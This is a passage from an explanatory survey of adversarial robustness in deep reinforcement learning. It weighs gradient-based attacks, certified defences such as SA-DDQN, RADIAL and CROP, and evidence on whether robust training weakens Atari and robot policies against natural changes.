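Low points in a plot of gradients can also be misleading. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference, none of which had a proof of robustness. Seven seemed robust because they gave the attacker no useful gradient. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

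Besides the missing and random gradients mentioned earlier, Athalye and colleagues describe very deep computations that make gradients vanish or explode. Nothing in SA-DDQN's design causes these problems, but a network can also learn to make attacks fail, for example by making its gradients point the wrong way. Training SA-DDQN with an attack encourages this, because the penalty falls whenever the inner attack fails to find a harmful perturbation. In the version trained with a computed bound, making an attack fail does not lower the penalty.

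Athalye and colleagues believe that adversarial training with projected gradient descent doesn't cause the problem in classifiers. This is somewhat reassuring about the attack-trained SA-DDQN, but there is less evidence about it because Zhang and colleagues report results of the 50-step attack only for the bound-trained policies.

A gradient can also be zero when nothing is wrong with the network. For their simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues penalise the shift in the policy's average action between the true observation and a perturbed one. The shift is zero at the true observation, which is its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero for any policy with a smooth average action, however fragile. They therefore start the search for a worse observation by adding random noise. Korkmaz's measure doesn't have this problem, but it too depends only on the gradient at the original frame. Two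 frames can have the same gradient even if the margin drops sharply a short distance from one and stays level around the other.

If gradients do mislead in some frames, the peaks in the plot could show where the gradient is informative rather than where the policy is most fragile. A policy that is equally fragile in every frame, but whose gradient is useless in nine frames out of ten, would appear sensitive only in the tenth. A certificate avoids this problem for the frames it covers, because its proof doesn't depend on the gradient at the original frame. In RoadRunner, more than half of the frames would still lack that assurance, even for the bound-trained policy.

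Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that a gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't increase the attack's success.

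For policies, researchers should apply these tests to the share of frames in which the attack changes the action. The return is a poor substitute because a changed action may be harmless or even helpful. For example, the return in Freeway was about 21 under Tekgul and Marchal's attacks. The attacks may have failed to change the action in many frames, or the changed actions may have done little harm.

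Passing all five tests wouldn't prove that the gradients are reliable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that researchers have come to treat the checklist as sufficient, although it doesn't capture every case. They studied defences that inject random noise into a classifier, which SA-DDQN doesn't do, but the same limitation applies to any defence.

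### Measurements that would settle the question

To find out what the peaks mean, researchers would need the margin, the absolute gradient and the certified radius for the same frames. They should include standard policies and both versions of SA-DDQN.

The gradient should be that of the margin, before the softmax. The sum of its absolute entries is the slope, which measures how fast the margin can shrink when every pixel may change by the same amount. Dividing the margin by this slope estimates how far each pixel must move before the action changes. Doubling all the Q-values leaves this estimate unchanged, so it can fairly compare policies whose Q-values differ in scale. For the policies in the earlier table, the estimate is 0.0100 for A, 0.0050 for B and 0.0027 for C, which correctly ranks C as the most vulnerable and A as the least.

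The certified radius is the radius of the largest ball for which the proof succeeds. A researcher can find it by repeating the bound calculation with different radii. Halving the range from 0 to 0.05 eight times narrows the answer to within 0.0002, about a twentieth of a brightness step. The true distance to a change of action lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeds. A wide gap between these two bounds would mean that the proof or the attack is weak in that frame.

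If the frames with peaks had large certified radii, the peaks would be artefacts of the measure. If their radii were just above 1/255, the certificate would still hold, but these frames would be the first to fail under slightly larger perturbations, and Korkmaz's warning would be useful to anyone who expects them. The worst result for certified training would be if the peaks were higher than any in the standard policy and occurred in frames without a certificate, where an attack inside the ball succeeded and lowered the return.

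All of this needs several training runs, because policies trained in the same way can differ greatly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) reports three runs of one adversarially trained DQN in BankHeist. The policies scored 1,200, 1,217 and 779 without an attack, and 96, 408 and 129 under an attack of size 5/255. A study that used only the second run would have reported a score under attack more than four times as high as a study that used only the first.

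Korkmaz collected frames over ten episodes, which shows the variation between episodes for one policy, but not the variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated training at least 11 times for their robots, but for Atari they report only the variation over 50 episodes. On a single graphics card of the time, they needed roughly 15 hours to train a standard Atari policy, 40 hours for SA-DDQN with an attack and 50 hours for SA-DDQN with a bound. Training each of the three five times in RoadRunner, Pong and Freeway would take about 1,575 hours, or about a week on ten such cards.

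## Does protection against tiny perturbations weaken a policy elsewhere?

A certificate at 1/255 covers changes of one brightness step per pixel, but ordinary changes in lighting are much larger. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, brightened whole Atari frames by 3.1 to 20 steps. The adversarially trained policy lost almost all of its performance, while the standard policy lost almost none. Korkmaz concludes that standard training produces more robust policies. If that holds generally, adopting these defences protects a policy against deliberate attacks, which may be rare, but makes it more vulnerable to ordinary changes, which are common.

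### Six changes that need no knowledge of the policy

Korkmaz's changes don't depend on the policy. The first adjusts brightness and contrast by turning each pixel value $s$ into $\alpha s + \beta$. The others are JPEG-style compression artefacts, a median blur (which replaces each pixel with the median of the small square around it), a rotation of a few degrees, a shift of one or two pixels, and a perspective change that moves the corners of the screen by up to three pixels.

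Korkmaz calculates the impact of a change as the lost score divided by the most the policy could lose, the same formula as for the performance drop in the earlier experiments. In Pong, a fall from 21 to −19.4 gives 40.4/42, or 0.96.

To compare such different changes with adversarial perturbations, Korkmaz needs a measure of how visible each one is, and uses a perceptual distance called LPIPS. It feeds the original and altered frames into an image-recognition network and compares the activations at several layers:

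$$\mathcal{P}(s,\hat s) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(y^l_{hw}(s) - y^l_{hw}(\hat s)\right)\right\|_2^2.$$

Here $y^l_{hw}$ is the normalised activation of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are its height and width, and $w_l$ is a fixed set of weights for the layer's channels. Earlier research found that this distance agrees fairly well with people's judgements of how alike two images look.

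On standard policies for five games, the natural changes did about as much damage as the Carlini-Wagner attack or more, and their perceptual distance was smaller in 27 of 30 cases. In JamesBond, the attack had an impact of 0.45 at a distance of 0.26, while a change of brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91 at a distance of 0.01. Standard policies are therefore also fragile to natural changes, and the dispute is only about whether robust training makes policies more fragile to them.

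A change with a small perceptual distance can still be obvious to a person or distort information the policy needs. One change in Pong multiplies each pixel value by 1.7 and adds 40, which turns a grey of 100 into 210. Anyone would notice that, although Korkmaz calls the changes imperceptible. The 3-degree rotation in Pong moves a paddle at the edge of an 84-by-84 screen about two pixels up or down relative to a ball in the middle, so the policy gets slightly wrong information about where the paddle is.

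### A brightness offset outside the ball

Korkmaz doesn't state the scale of the brightness offset $\beta$, but the Riverraid settings imply it: $\alpha$ is 2.4 and $\beta$ is −275. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, subtracting 275 would turn every frame black, so they must run from 0 to 255. An offset of 3.1 to 20 is therefore 3.1 to 20 times the 1/255 radius of the ball that SA-DDQN and RADIAL train against. Converting a frame to greyscale and shrinking it doesn't change this, because both steps average pixel values, which preserves a uniform offset. The result doesn't contradict any certificate at 1/255, because no such certificate applies to frames shifted this far.

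The lower end is close to where Tekgul and Marchal found that SA-DDQN's protection in Pong fails, between 2.6 and 5.1 steps. But they computed their perturbations to defeat the policy, and the same perturbations defeated the standard policy at 2.6 steps or less. Korkmaz's result is new because a change that nobody designed to defeat a policy defeats the defended policy but not the standard one.

A linear example shows how training could cause this reversal. Suppose that the margin is 1 and depends on a weighted sum of 7,056 pixels. In the standard policy, half of the weights are +1 and half are −1. An attacker who moves every pixel by 1/255 in the harmful direction can lower the margin by about 28, which changes the action. Brightening all the pixels equally has no effect, because the weights cancel. In the defended policy, every weight is −0.02. The same attack lowers the margin by only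 0.55, so it is possible to certify that no perturbation of that size changes the action. But because the weights no longer cancel, brightening every pixel by 3.1/255 lowers the margin by 1.7 and changes the action.

The penalties in SA-DDQN and RADIAL keep the sum of the absolute weights small but don't encourage the weights to cancel. Whether real policies behave like this example is an open question. A researcher could check by comparing the plain sum of the gradient's entries with the sum of their absolute values in both kinds of policy. A uniform offset is the lowest-frequency pattern, so the result fits Korkmaz's earlier finding that the smallest perturbations of SA-DDQN policies concentrate at low frequencies.

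### Settings at which nearly every policy fails

Korkmaz also compared the three kinds of training at one fixed strength per change. The table gives the impact on each policy.

| Change | BankHeist, standard | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
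| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures can't support the claim that standard training produces more robust policies. Korkmaz took the settings from the experiments on standard policies, which already lost at least 96% of what they could lose under them. No other policy could do noticeably worse, and the largest disadvantage for a defended policy is 0.038. As Korkmaz points out, the settings weren't chosen to hurt adversarially trained policies, but they are so strong that they hide any difference in robustness between the two kinds of policy.

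Under blur, SA-DDQN does better than the standard policy in both BankHeist and Pong. In BankHeist it loses almost none of its score, while the standard policy loses nearly all of its own. In Pong it still loses most of its score. RADIAL gets no such benefit in BankHeist, so this isn't a general effect of robust training. Korkmaz doesn't explain why SA-DDQN does better.

The case for standard training therefore rests on a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. This design is better because it can show which policy fails first. Korkmaz reports that the standard policies were more robust over a wide range of strengths, and gives the brightness result as the main example. But the experiment didn't include blur, the one change that clearly favoured SA-DDQN. Korkmaz also doesn't say which game the brightness result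 comes from, or whether the failing policy was trained with SA-DDQN or RADIAL.

Adversarial training can also protect a policy against perturbations larger than those it trained on. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports returns in RoadRunner under projected gradient descent at three increasing radii. An SA-DDQN policy trained with computed bounds scored 44,960, 20,910 and 3,074, while RADIAL scored 45,990, 42,162 and 23,248. At the second and third radii, neither policy had a certificate in any frame. The standard policy in Li and colleagues' earlier tests scored 0 at 1/255, so against this attack the defended policies remain far ahead well outside their training range. Whether they are stronger or weaker than a standard policy there depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

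### A robot that follows a person

The best-known evidence of a practical drawback comes from robots trained on labelled examples rather than rewards. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes a wheeled robot built to follow a person from about a metre away. One network recognises gestures in a camera image to switch the robot on and off. Another uses a laser scan of 541 distances to choose one of seven driving commands. The team tested both networks on the physical robot in seven scenarios.

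They trained the gesture network against gradient-sign attacks of 0, 1 and 2 brightness steps, and it misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures respectively. The 18 errors are weak evidence that robustness reduces accuracy, because the network hardly became robust. It classified only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, about what guessing among three classes would achieve. The team had fine-tuned only the last few layers of a network trained on ordinary photographs, which may have left it unable to learn the task under attack.

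The laser network is a better test because its training produced a proof, based on interval bounds, that the robot never drives forward when the scan shows something within 20 cm. At the first level of strictness, the proof applies if three neighbouring rays are that short. At the second, one short ray is enough, and the third also covers scans with longer distances on the other rays. The standard network handled all seven scenarios, while the certified networks handled five, four and none, in order of increasing strictness. But an attack could make the standard network drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead.

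At the first two levels, the failures happened only when the robot was driving forward, for example through a narrow hallway or around boxes. These situations are close to those where the guarantee forbids driving forward. It seems that the network learned in training to stop where driving forward is forbidden and generalized this to safe situations that look similar. Protection in one region could plausibly cause errors just outside it in this way.

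Lechner and colleagues also give a theorem, but it is weaker evidence of a trade-off than the experiment. Training stops once the worst loss inside the protected regions is at most $\delta$. If the average training loss is at least $\delta$, and the loss on new data is no lower than the training loss, then the expected loss outside the regions is at least as high as inside. This compares losses inside and outside the regions for the same network. A trade-off requires the loss outside to be higher than it would have been after standard training, which the theorem doesn't show.

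### Larger networks and better training

A year later, most of the same team asked whether newer methods had removed the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues trained 456 models and tried five remedies: larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, different training settings, and adversarial weight perturbation, which adds harmful noise to the network's weights during training.

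In one task, networks steered a simulated car from camera images. They learned from drives in summer and winter, and were tested on 100 runs in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most standard networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None of the networks drove safely after training against large perturbations, and adversarial training made all of them worse in the two new conditions, especially autumn. This supports Korkmaz's claim in a different task and with a realistic change in driving conditions.

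The gesture task gave a more complicated result. This time the team trained all the layers and tested the networks on newly collected images. It measured accuracy under attack using perturbations of 8 brightness steps.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Standard | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, 8 steps | 60.7% | 51.8% |
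| ResNet101 | Adversarial, 8 steps | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Large vision transformer | Standard | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, 8 steps | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, 8 steps, with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Low accuracy after adversarial training can reflect a failure of training rather than a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, as the ResNet101 result shows. Of the 459 new images, 190 show no command, so a network that always answered "no command" would be right 41.4% of the time. The adversarially trained ResNet101 scored almost exactly that, so it had probably stopped responding to the images.

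Once the team added weight perturbation, the large vision transformer did slightly better on new images than the same network did after standard training, and far better under attack. A smaller transformer with standard training was still more accurate, at 94.1%. Lechner and colleagues conclude overall that the drawbacks of adversarial training outweigh these improvements by an order of magnitude. But for this network and this task, most of the apparent trade-off came from how the network was trained. The driving experiment didn't test a transformer with weight perturbation.

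The remedies barely helped the certified laser network. Making it 16 times larger raised its accuracy at the strictest level only from 51.8% to 53.9%, compared with about 85% without a guarantee. Either guaranteeing robustness itself makes a network drive worse, or interval bounds are too loose for a network to satisfy them and still drive well.

### Policies that respond too little

Robust training can also fail in the opposite way, by making a network ignore changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered images until people saw a different digit, while keeping every pixel within 0.4 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tested the altered images on a classifier whose certified accuracy against changes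 of that size was at least 87%.

The classifier matched the human labels on 63% of 100 images altered by an algorithm, but on only 12% of 50 images that one of the researchers drew by hand. The proof correctly guaranteed that changes of up to 0.4 would not alter the classifier's answer, but that guarantee is only desirable if no such change turns one digit into another. Some did, and the classifier kept giving the old answer.

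This is a failure of Li and colleagues' consistency assumption, which says that every observation in the ball has the same best action. For example, if a robot's sensors measure positions, a policy certified against large errors may also fail to respond to a real movement.

Training with a smaller ball may not avoid the problem, because Tramèr and colleagues found that excessive invariance spreads beyond the trained range. Classifiers trained against changes of 0.2 were more vulnerable than undefended ones to digits altered by 0.3 or more. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but classifiers trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one. No comparable test of Atari policies seems to exist. It would involve making small changes that call for a different action, such as moving a faint object in a frame, and counting how often each policy responds.

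### Changing the environment

Korkmaz changed only the picture, whereas Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, changed the game itself. They used Overcooked, in which two characters cook and serve soup, and placed up to three onions or dishes on counters or onions in a pot before play began. The policy sees these objects correctly and could work around them. One policy they tested was trained with RADIAL against changes of up to 1/255.

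The table compares it with a standard self-play policy on the six kitchen layouts. The attack searches for objects and places that make the policy's usual actions less likely.

| Layout | Standard, unchanged | Standard, attacked | RADIAL, unchanged | RADIAL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 | 36.8 | 273.6 | 103.1 |
| Cross | 399.5 | 5.0 | 287.6 | 51.1 |
| Double Rings | 325.2 | 39.4 | 204.6 | 15.1 |
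| Double Counters | 304.7 | 9.3 | 218.4 | 53.3 |
| Matrix | 320.6 | 10.8 | 202.2 | 14.7 |
| Clear Division | 549.5 | 4.9 | 303.5 | 25.3 |

In the unchanged kitchens, RADIAL scored between 20% and 45% less than the standard policy, so the defence clearly hurt performance there, though the standard policy's extra training may explain part of the gap. Under attack, RADIAL did better in five of the six layouts, even though putting an onion on a counter is very different from the 1/255 changes it was trained to resist. It also did better in four layouts when the objects were placed at random. These results are evidence against the idea that protecting a policy from tiny perturbations generally weakens it against larger ones. The protection was still poor, since even RADIAL lost most of its score.

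Wang and Liu got much better results by training on altered kitchens. Their method first teaches the policy to act in an altered kitchen much as it did in the original, then trains it further by reinforcement learning. In the Coordination Ring, the resulting policy scored 372.8 in the unchanged kitchen and 197.2 under attack. It beat the standard policy in the unchanged version of all six layouts, so robustness to this kind of change did not weaken ordinary play.

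Other studies also find that training against one kind of disturbance sometimes helps with others. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trained a policy against an adversary that disturbed the robot's actions. The policy still scored 89.3 in Hopper when the disturbances were random, although the paper concludes that its robustness was not fully independent of the kind of disturbance. Nakanishi and colleagues note that policies trained against an adversary that interferes with the physics, for instance by pushing the robot, also cope better with changes in friction or mass. These results don't directly contradict Korkmaz, because the adversaries disturb the robot's movements, while SA-DDQN and RADIAL protect against altered observations. But they are evidence against a general rule that training for one kind of robustness reduces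 another.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide a benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium*, that researchers could use to test this more widely. It has over 60 tasks, mostly in robotics, and can disturb what the policy observes, the reward it receives, the action it takes or the environment. In two robot-arm tasks, they varied linked features of the environment together, such as a door's distance and the height of its handle. ATLA, which trains against a learned adversary, was less stable than RSC, a method designed for such linked changes. But the disturbances were present during training as well as testing, and the comparison didn't include a standard policy, SA-DDQN or RADIAL, so it doesn't answer Korkmaz's question.

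### Is it fair to test a defence outside its threat model?

The obvious defence of these methods is that each should be judged by its own threat model, which states what an attacker can do. SA-DDQN and RADIAL are designed to protect against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, which doesn't cover rotating the screen. Even critics of robust training accept part of this argument. Tramèr and colleagues mark the results in which their altered digits exceed a defence's limits and say that these shouldn't count as attacks. Wang and Liu say that existing defences are weak in their kitchen experiments because the threat model is different.

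The counterargument is that real disturbances aren't limited to those in the threat model. Gu and colleagues argue that robust policies remain vulnerable in practice partly because each is designed for a single type of disruption, while a deployed robot may face sensor noise, worn motors and a changed workspace at once.

The defenders are right that the certificate still holds, however badly the policy handles a brighter screen. But their reply doesn't address Korkmaz's comparison with standard training, which has no threat model that covers brightness either. A designer choosing between the two policies needs to know whether the adversarially trained one handles brightness changes worse, and has to weigh how likely an attack inside the perturbation ball is against how likely the lighting is to change.

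### A real trade-off or poor tuning?

Even if the brightness result holds up in more games, it could have two explanations. Perhaps no policy can be both certified at 1/255 and tolerant of brighter frames, or perhaps such policies exist but current training methods don't produce them.

For brightness alone, the first explanation seems unlikely. A network could begin by subtracting each frame's average brightness from every pixel. Uniform offsets would then have no effect, except where pixels are already at the top of the scale. This subtraction is linear, so the usual bounds could still pass through it. A game where overall brightness carries important information would be an exception.

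There is also direct evidence that the details of training matter. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty like SA-DDQN's to RADIAL. In Hopper, the return without an attack fell from 3,487 to 2,877, while the worst return under attack rose from 859 to 1,054. That looks like a trade-off, although the scores vary too much to be sure. In another task, a further variant of RADIAL scored higher than this combination both without an attack (5,585 against 4,588) and under the worst one (4,644 against 3,977), so it was possible to improve on the combination without giving up either score. The strength of the training attack matters too. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attacks that are too strong can stop a policy from learning, and attacks that are too weak don't make it robust. The effects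 of a badly chosen strength could therefore easily be mistaken for a trade-off.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train policies at several radii, for example 0, 0.5, 1 and 3 brightness steps. They would give every policy the same number of training steps and tune the learning rate and penalty weight separately at each radius. They would also vary the network size and train each version at least five times. For each policy, they would measure the certification rate, the return without changes, and the strength at which each natural change halves the return. Measuring this halfway point avoids the problem with Korkmaz's table, in which almost every policy had already lost most of its score.

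The researchers would then repeat the training with random brightness changes, for both standard and certified policies. Suppose a standard policy loses half its return when brightness is offset by 40 steps, and a certified policy does so at 5. If the added training raised the certified policy's offset to 40 without changing its certification rate, the original weakness came from the lack of brightness changes in training. If every gain in tolerance lowered the certification rate, that would suggest a real conflict between the two kinds of robustness. To check that the policy hadn't just learned to pass the brightness test, they should also measure its tolerance of changes absent from training, such as rotation and compression.

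A conflict would be harder to prove than a gap in training, because failing to find a good policy doesn't show that none exists. The case for a conflict would be strongest if it remained in much larger networks and under tighter bounds. Making Lechner and colleagues' laser network larger barely helped at the strictest level, but they used only interval bounds, so nobody knows whether tighter bounds would help.

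## What a certificate covers over a whole episode

The certificates discussed so far guarantee the policy's action in one state at a time. People who deploy a policy usually want a guarantee that the return of an episode will stay above some bound, or that the policy will never enter a forbidden state, such as a collision. Single-state certificates guarantee either of these only under conditions that trained policies often fail to meet.

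### From one state to a thousand

Suppose that every state a policy visits in an episode has a certificate. In the first state the attacker can't change the action, so the game moves to the same second state as it would have without an attack. That state has a certificate too, so the third state is also the same, and so on to the end. The attack therefore leaves the return unchanged. (If the game has random elements, this holds for each particular sequence of random outcomes.)

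This argument fails if even one state in the episode is uncertified. At a certification rate of 99%, an episode of 1,000 steps contains ten uncertified states on average. If an attacker changes the action in one of them, the game may move to a state that the policy never visited during measurement, where the certification rate is unknown. In Pong, for example, the rate could still be 99% when the paddle is at the wrong end of the screen, or it could be zero.

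The share of certified states also doesn't show how the uncertified states are spread across episodes. If every episode has 1,000 steps, a rate of 99% could mean ten uncertified states in each episode, or 1,000 in one episode out of 100. No episode has a guaranteed return in the first case, while 99% of them do in the second. The share of episodes with no uncertified states would be more useful for judging returns.

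Even a perfect record supports only a statistical claim about new episodes. If a policy wins 50 independent games of Pong by 21 to 0 and every frame has a certificate, we can be 95% confident that at least 94% of new games would have the same result, because $0.94^{50}$ is about 0.05. The attacker might make the policy lose every point in the other 6%, so the guaranteed average return is about 18.6. This assumes the new games come from the same distribution as the 50 tested ones.

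An action can also be unsafe even if perturbations can't change it. For example, a policy might steer into a wall with or without them. Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that their robot never drives forward when its laser scan shows something within 20 cm, but their proof also covers only one moment. A robot that needs 30 cm to stop could obey this rule and still hit the obstacle, so a proof that it won't collide would also need a model of how the robot and the things around it move.

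How far a bound on the return limits collisions depends on the rewards. Suppose a delivery robot can earn at most 100 in an episode, and at most −900 in an episode with a collision. If its expected return is at least 90, collisions can happen in at most 1% of episodes. But if an episode with a collision can earn as much as 60, the same bound allows collisions in up to 25% of them.

### Acting on the worst estimate

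Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use bounds to choose actions while the policy is running. Their method, CARRL, can be added to an already trained DQN. At each step the true state lies somewhere in a ball around the observed one, so CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over this ball and takes the action with the highest bound.

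For example, a robot's network might value passing close to a person at 5 and going around at 4. If the person could be slightly nearer than the sensor reports, these values might fall to 1 and 3. An ordinary DQN would pass close to the person, while CARRL would go around.

The bound applies to the network's estimate, which may differ from the true return. A follow-up paper, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that a DQN will not converge exactly to the true Q-values and that the bounds ought to account for this. Even with perfect Q-values, a second problem would remain, because a Q-value is the return if the policy plays well from the next state onwards, and an attacker who perturbs every observation can prevent that.

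CARRL still helped in practice. In cartpole, where a policy has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps, random noise with a scale of 0.25 cut a standard DQN's return from 199 to 141. With CARRL set for errors of up to 0.05, the return under the same noise was 180. Almost all of the noisy observations had errors larger than 0.05, so the guarantee doesn't cover this result. Wu and colleagues left CARRL out of their Atari tests because they say it suits only tasks with few inputs.

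### The greedy worst case

To estimate how bad a whole episode could get, Oikarinen and colleagues simulate one in which an attacker chooses the actions. At each step, they compute the network's output for every action, along with lower and upper limits on that output for inputs inside the ball. An action counts as possible if its upper limit reaches the highest of all the lower limits. They take the possible action with the lowest output, collect the reward, and repeat until the episode ends.

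Suppose the outputs are 0.80 for "up", 0.78 for "stay" and 0.30 for "down", with limits of 0.70 to 0.90, 0.65 to 0.88 and 0.10 to 0.50. The highest lower limit is 0.70. The upper limits for "up" and "stay" are above it, so both actions are possible, but the upper limit for "down" is below it, so "down" isn't. The procedure therefore plays "stay", which has the lower output of the two possible actions.

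Computing the total reward, which Oikarinen and colleagues call the greedy worst-case reward, takes only one run per episode. But it isn't a lower bound on the return, because the worst action now may not lead to the worst outcome later. In the earlier example, where a policy can stop for 0.5 or continue to a state worth 1 or 0, the greedy procedure makes the policy stop and gives a total of 0.5. An attacker who lets it continue and attacks later can bring the return down to 0.

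The result can also be too pessimistic, since loose limits may include actions that no attacker could cause. The greedy procedure relies on the network's ratings to identify the worst action. Korkmaz found that robustly trained policies lost less from their worst-rated action than from their second-rated one, so the procedure could pick fairly harmless actions and make such a policy look safer than it is.

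### Searching every sequence an attacker could cause

CROP, the framework by Wu and colleagues, can give a true lower bound. It starts from the certified radii of the smoothed policy, which averages Q-values over many noisy copies of each observation. With Q-values between 0 and 1 and noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, smoothed values of 0.80 and 0.30 for the best two actions gave a radius of 0.068. That calculation assumed exact averages. With $m$ noisy copies, each average may be off by up to

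$$\Delta = (V_{\max} - V_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. For 10,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\Delta$ is 0.012. CROP lowers the best value and raises the second-best by this amount, so the certified radius becomes

$$r = \frac{0.1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(0.788) - \Phi^{-1}(0.312)\right] = 0.05 \times (0.799 + 0.490) = 0.064.$$

The sampling error has little effect here. But if the smoothed values were 0.80 and 0.78, the possible errors would exceed the gap between them, and the state would get no certificate. Certifying even a tiny radius would take about 15,000 copies.

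The same formula gives a radius for each lower-ranked action if that action's smoothed value replaces the second-best action's value. An attack smaller than this radius can't make the policy take that action or any ranked below it. CROP can therefore list every action that an attack of a given size might make the policy take in a state.

The search then follows every action that an attack might cause. Suppose the policy prefers "up" in the first state, and the radii are 0.02 for "stay" and 0.07 for "down". After "up", the game reaches a state with a radius of 0.05, and the policy earns 1. After "stay", it reaches a state with a radius of 0.01, where the right action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Against attacks smaller than 0.02, only the first path is possible, so the certified return is 1. At 0.03, the attacker may cause "stay" and then the wrong action, so the certified return drops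 to 0. The state after "stay" never appears in an undisturbed episode, so a certification rate measured on such episodes couldn't reveal the danger.

CROP starts with an attack size of zero and keeps a queue of the sizes at which another action becomes possible. At each size in turn, it explores the new branches and records the lowest return found. If the game has no negative rewards, it can abandon a branch as soon as the reward collected on it reaches the lowest return so far.

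This bound takes delayed harm into account, but the search needs a deterministic game, a fixed starting state and a way to return to earlier states. The search can also take exponential time. If an attacker can choose between two actions at each of 50 steps, there may be more than $10^{15}$ sequences to explore.

The chance of error also grows with the search. If each state's certificate is wrong with probability $\alpha$, Wu and colleagues put the confidence in the whole result at $(1-\alpha)^N$, where $N$ is the number of states in which an attack is possible. They argue that $N$ is typically small because attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but in their threat model the attacker perturbs every state. With 1,000 such states, 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005. An $\alpha$ this small is still practical, because it makes $\Delta$ only about 1.8 times as large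 as it is when $\alpha$ is 0.05.

### Why an observant attacker needs a new proof

CROP's other method for returns avoids the search by treating the whole episode as one large input. The policy adds fresh noise to each observation, and the researchers play many noisy episodes and record the returns. If an attacker may add a perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, the whole sequence has a length of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. The $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is then at least as high as the percentile

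$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the noisy returns without an attack. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\sigma = 0.03$ and 1,000 steps, the median under attack is at least the 15th percentile without one. A similar bound on the average is much weaker. For a game with returns from −21 to 21, it allows a loss of 35 points at the same settings, and Wu and colleagues themselves consider it too loose for practical use.

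The proof requires the perturbations to be independent of the noise, but an attacker who watches the policy can make them depend on it. Suppose a paddle moves up when the noise in the first observation is positive and down when it is negative. The attacker can infer the sign of the noise from the movement, then brighten a pixel in the second observation if the paddle moved up and darken it if the paddle moved down. The usual proof for smoothing compares the noise distribution with a copy shifted by one fixed vector. Here half of the distribution has shifted one way and half the other, so the comparison fails. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee from this method doesn't hold against such an adaptive attacker, although the guarantee from their search does.

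Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing proof. Their attacker may use everything that has happened so far and may spend more on important frames than on others. The only limit is a total budget $B$ for the episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2} \leq B.$$

They first show that an attacker gains nothing from choosing at random, because some fixed rule always does at least as much damage. They then work backwards through the episode. Once the earlier events are given, the last two perturbations are just a shift of the noise. Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so in the worst case only the length of the shift matters. The proof can therefore replace the two perturbations with a single earlier one of the same total length. Repeating this step eventually puts the whole budget into one pixel of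 the first observation, which leaves two ordinary bell curves a distance $B$ apart. If an event happens with probability at least $p$ without an attack, its probability under attack is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

If a noisy policy wins 95% of its rounds without an attacker, it wins at least $\Phi(1.645 - 1) = 74\%$ against any attacker with a budget of $\sigma$. If the budget doubles, the guarantee falls to 36%.

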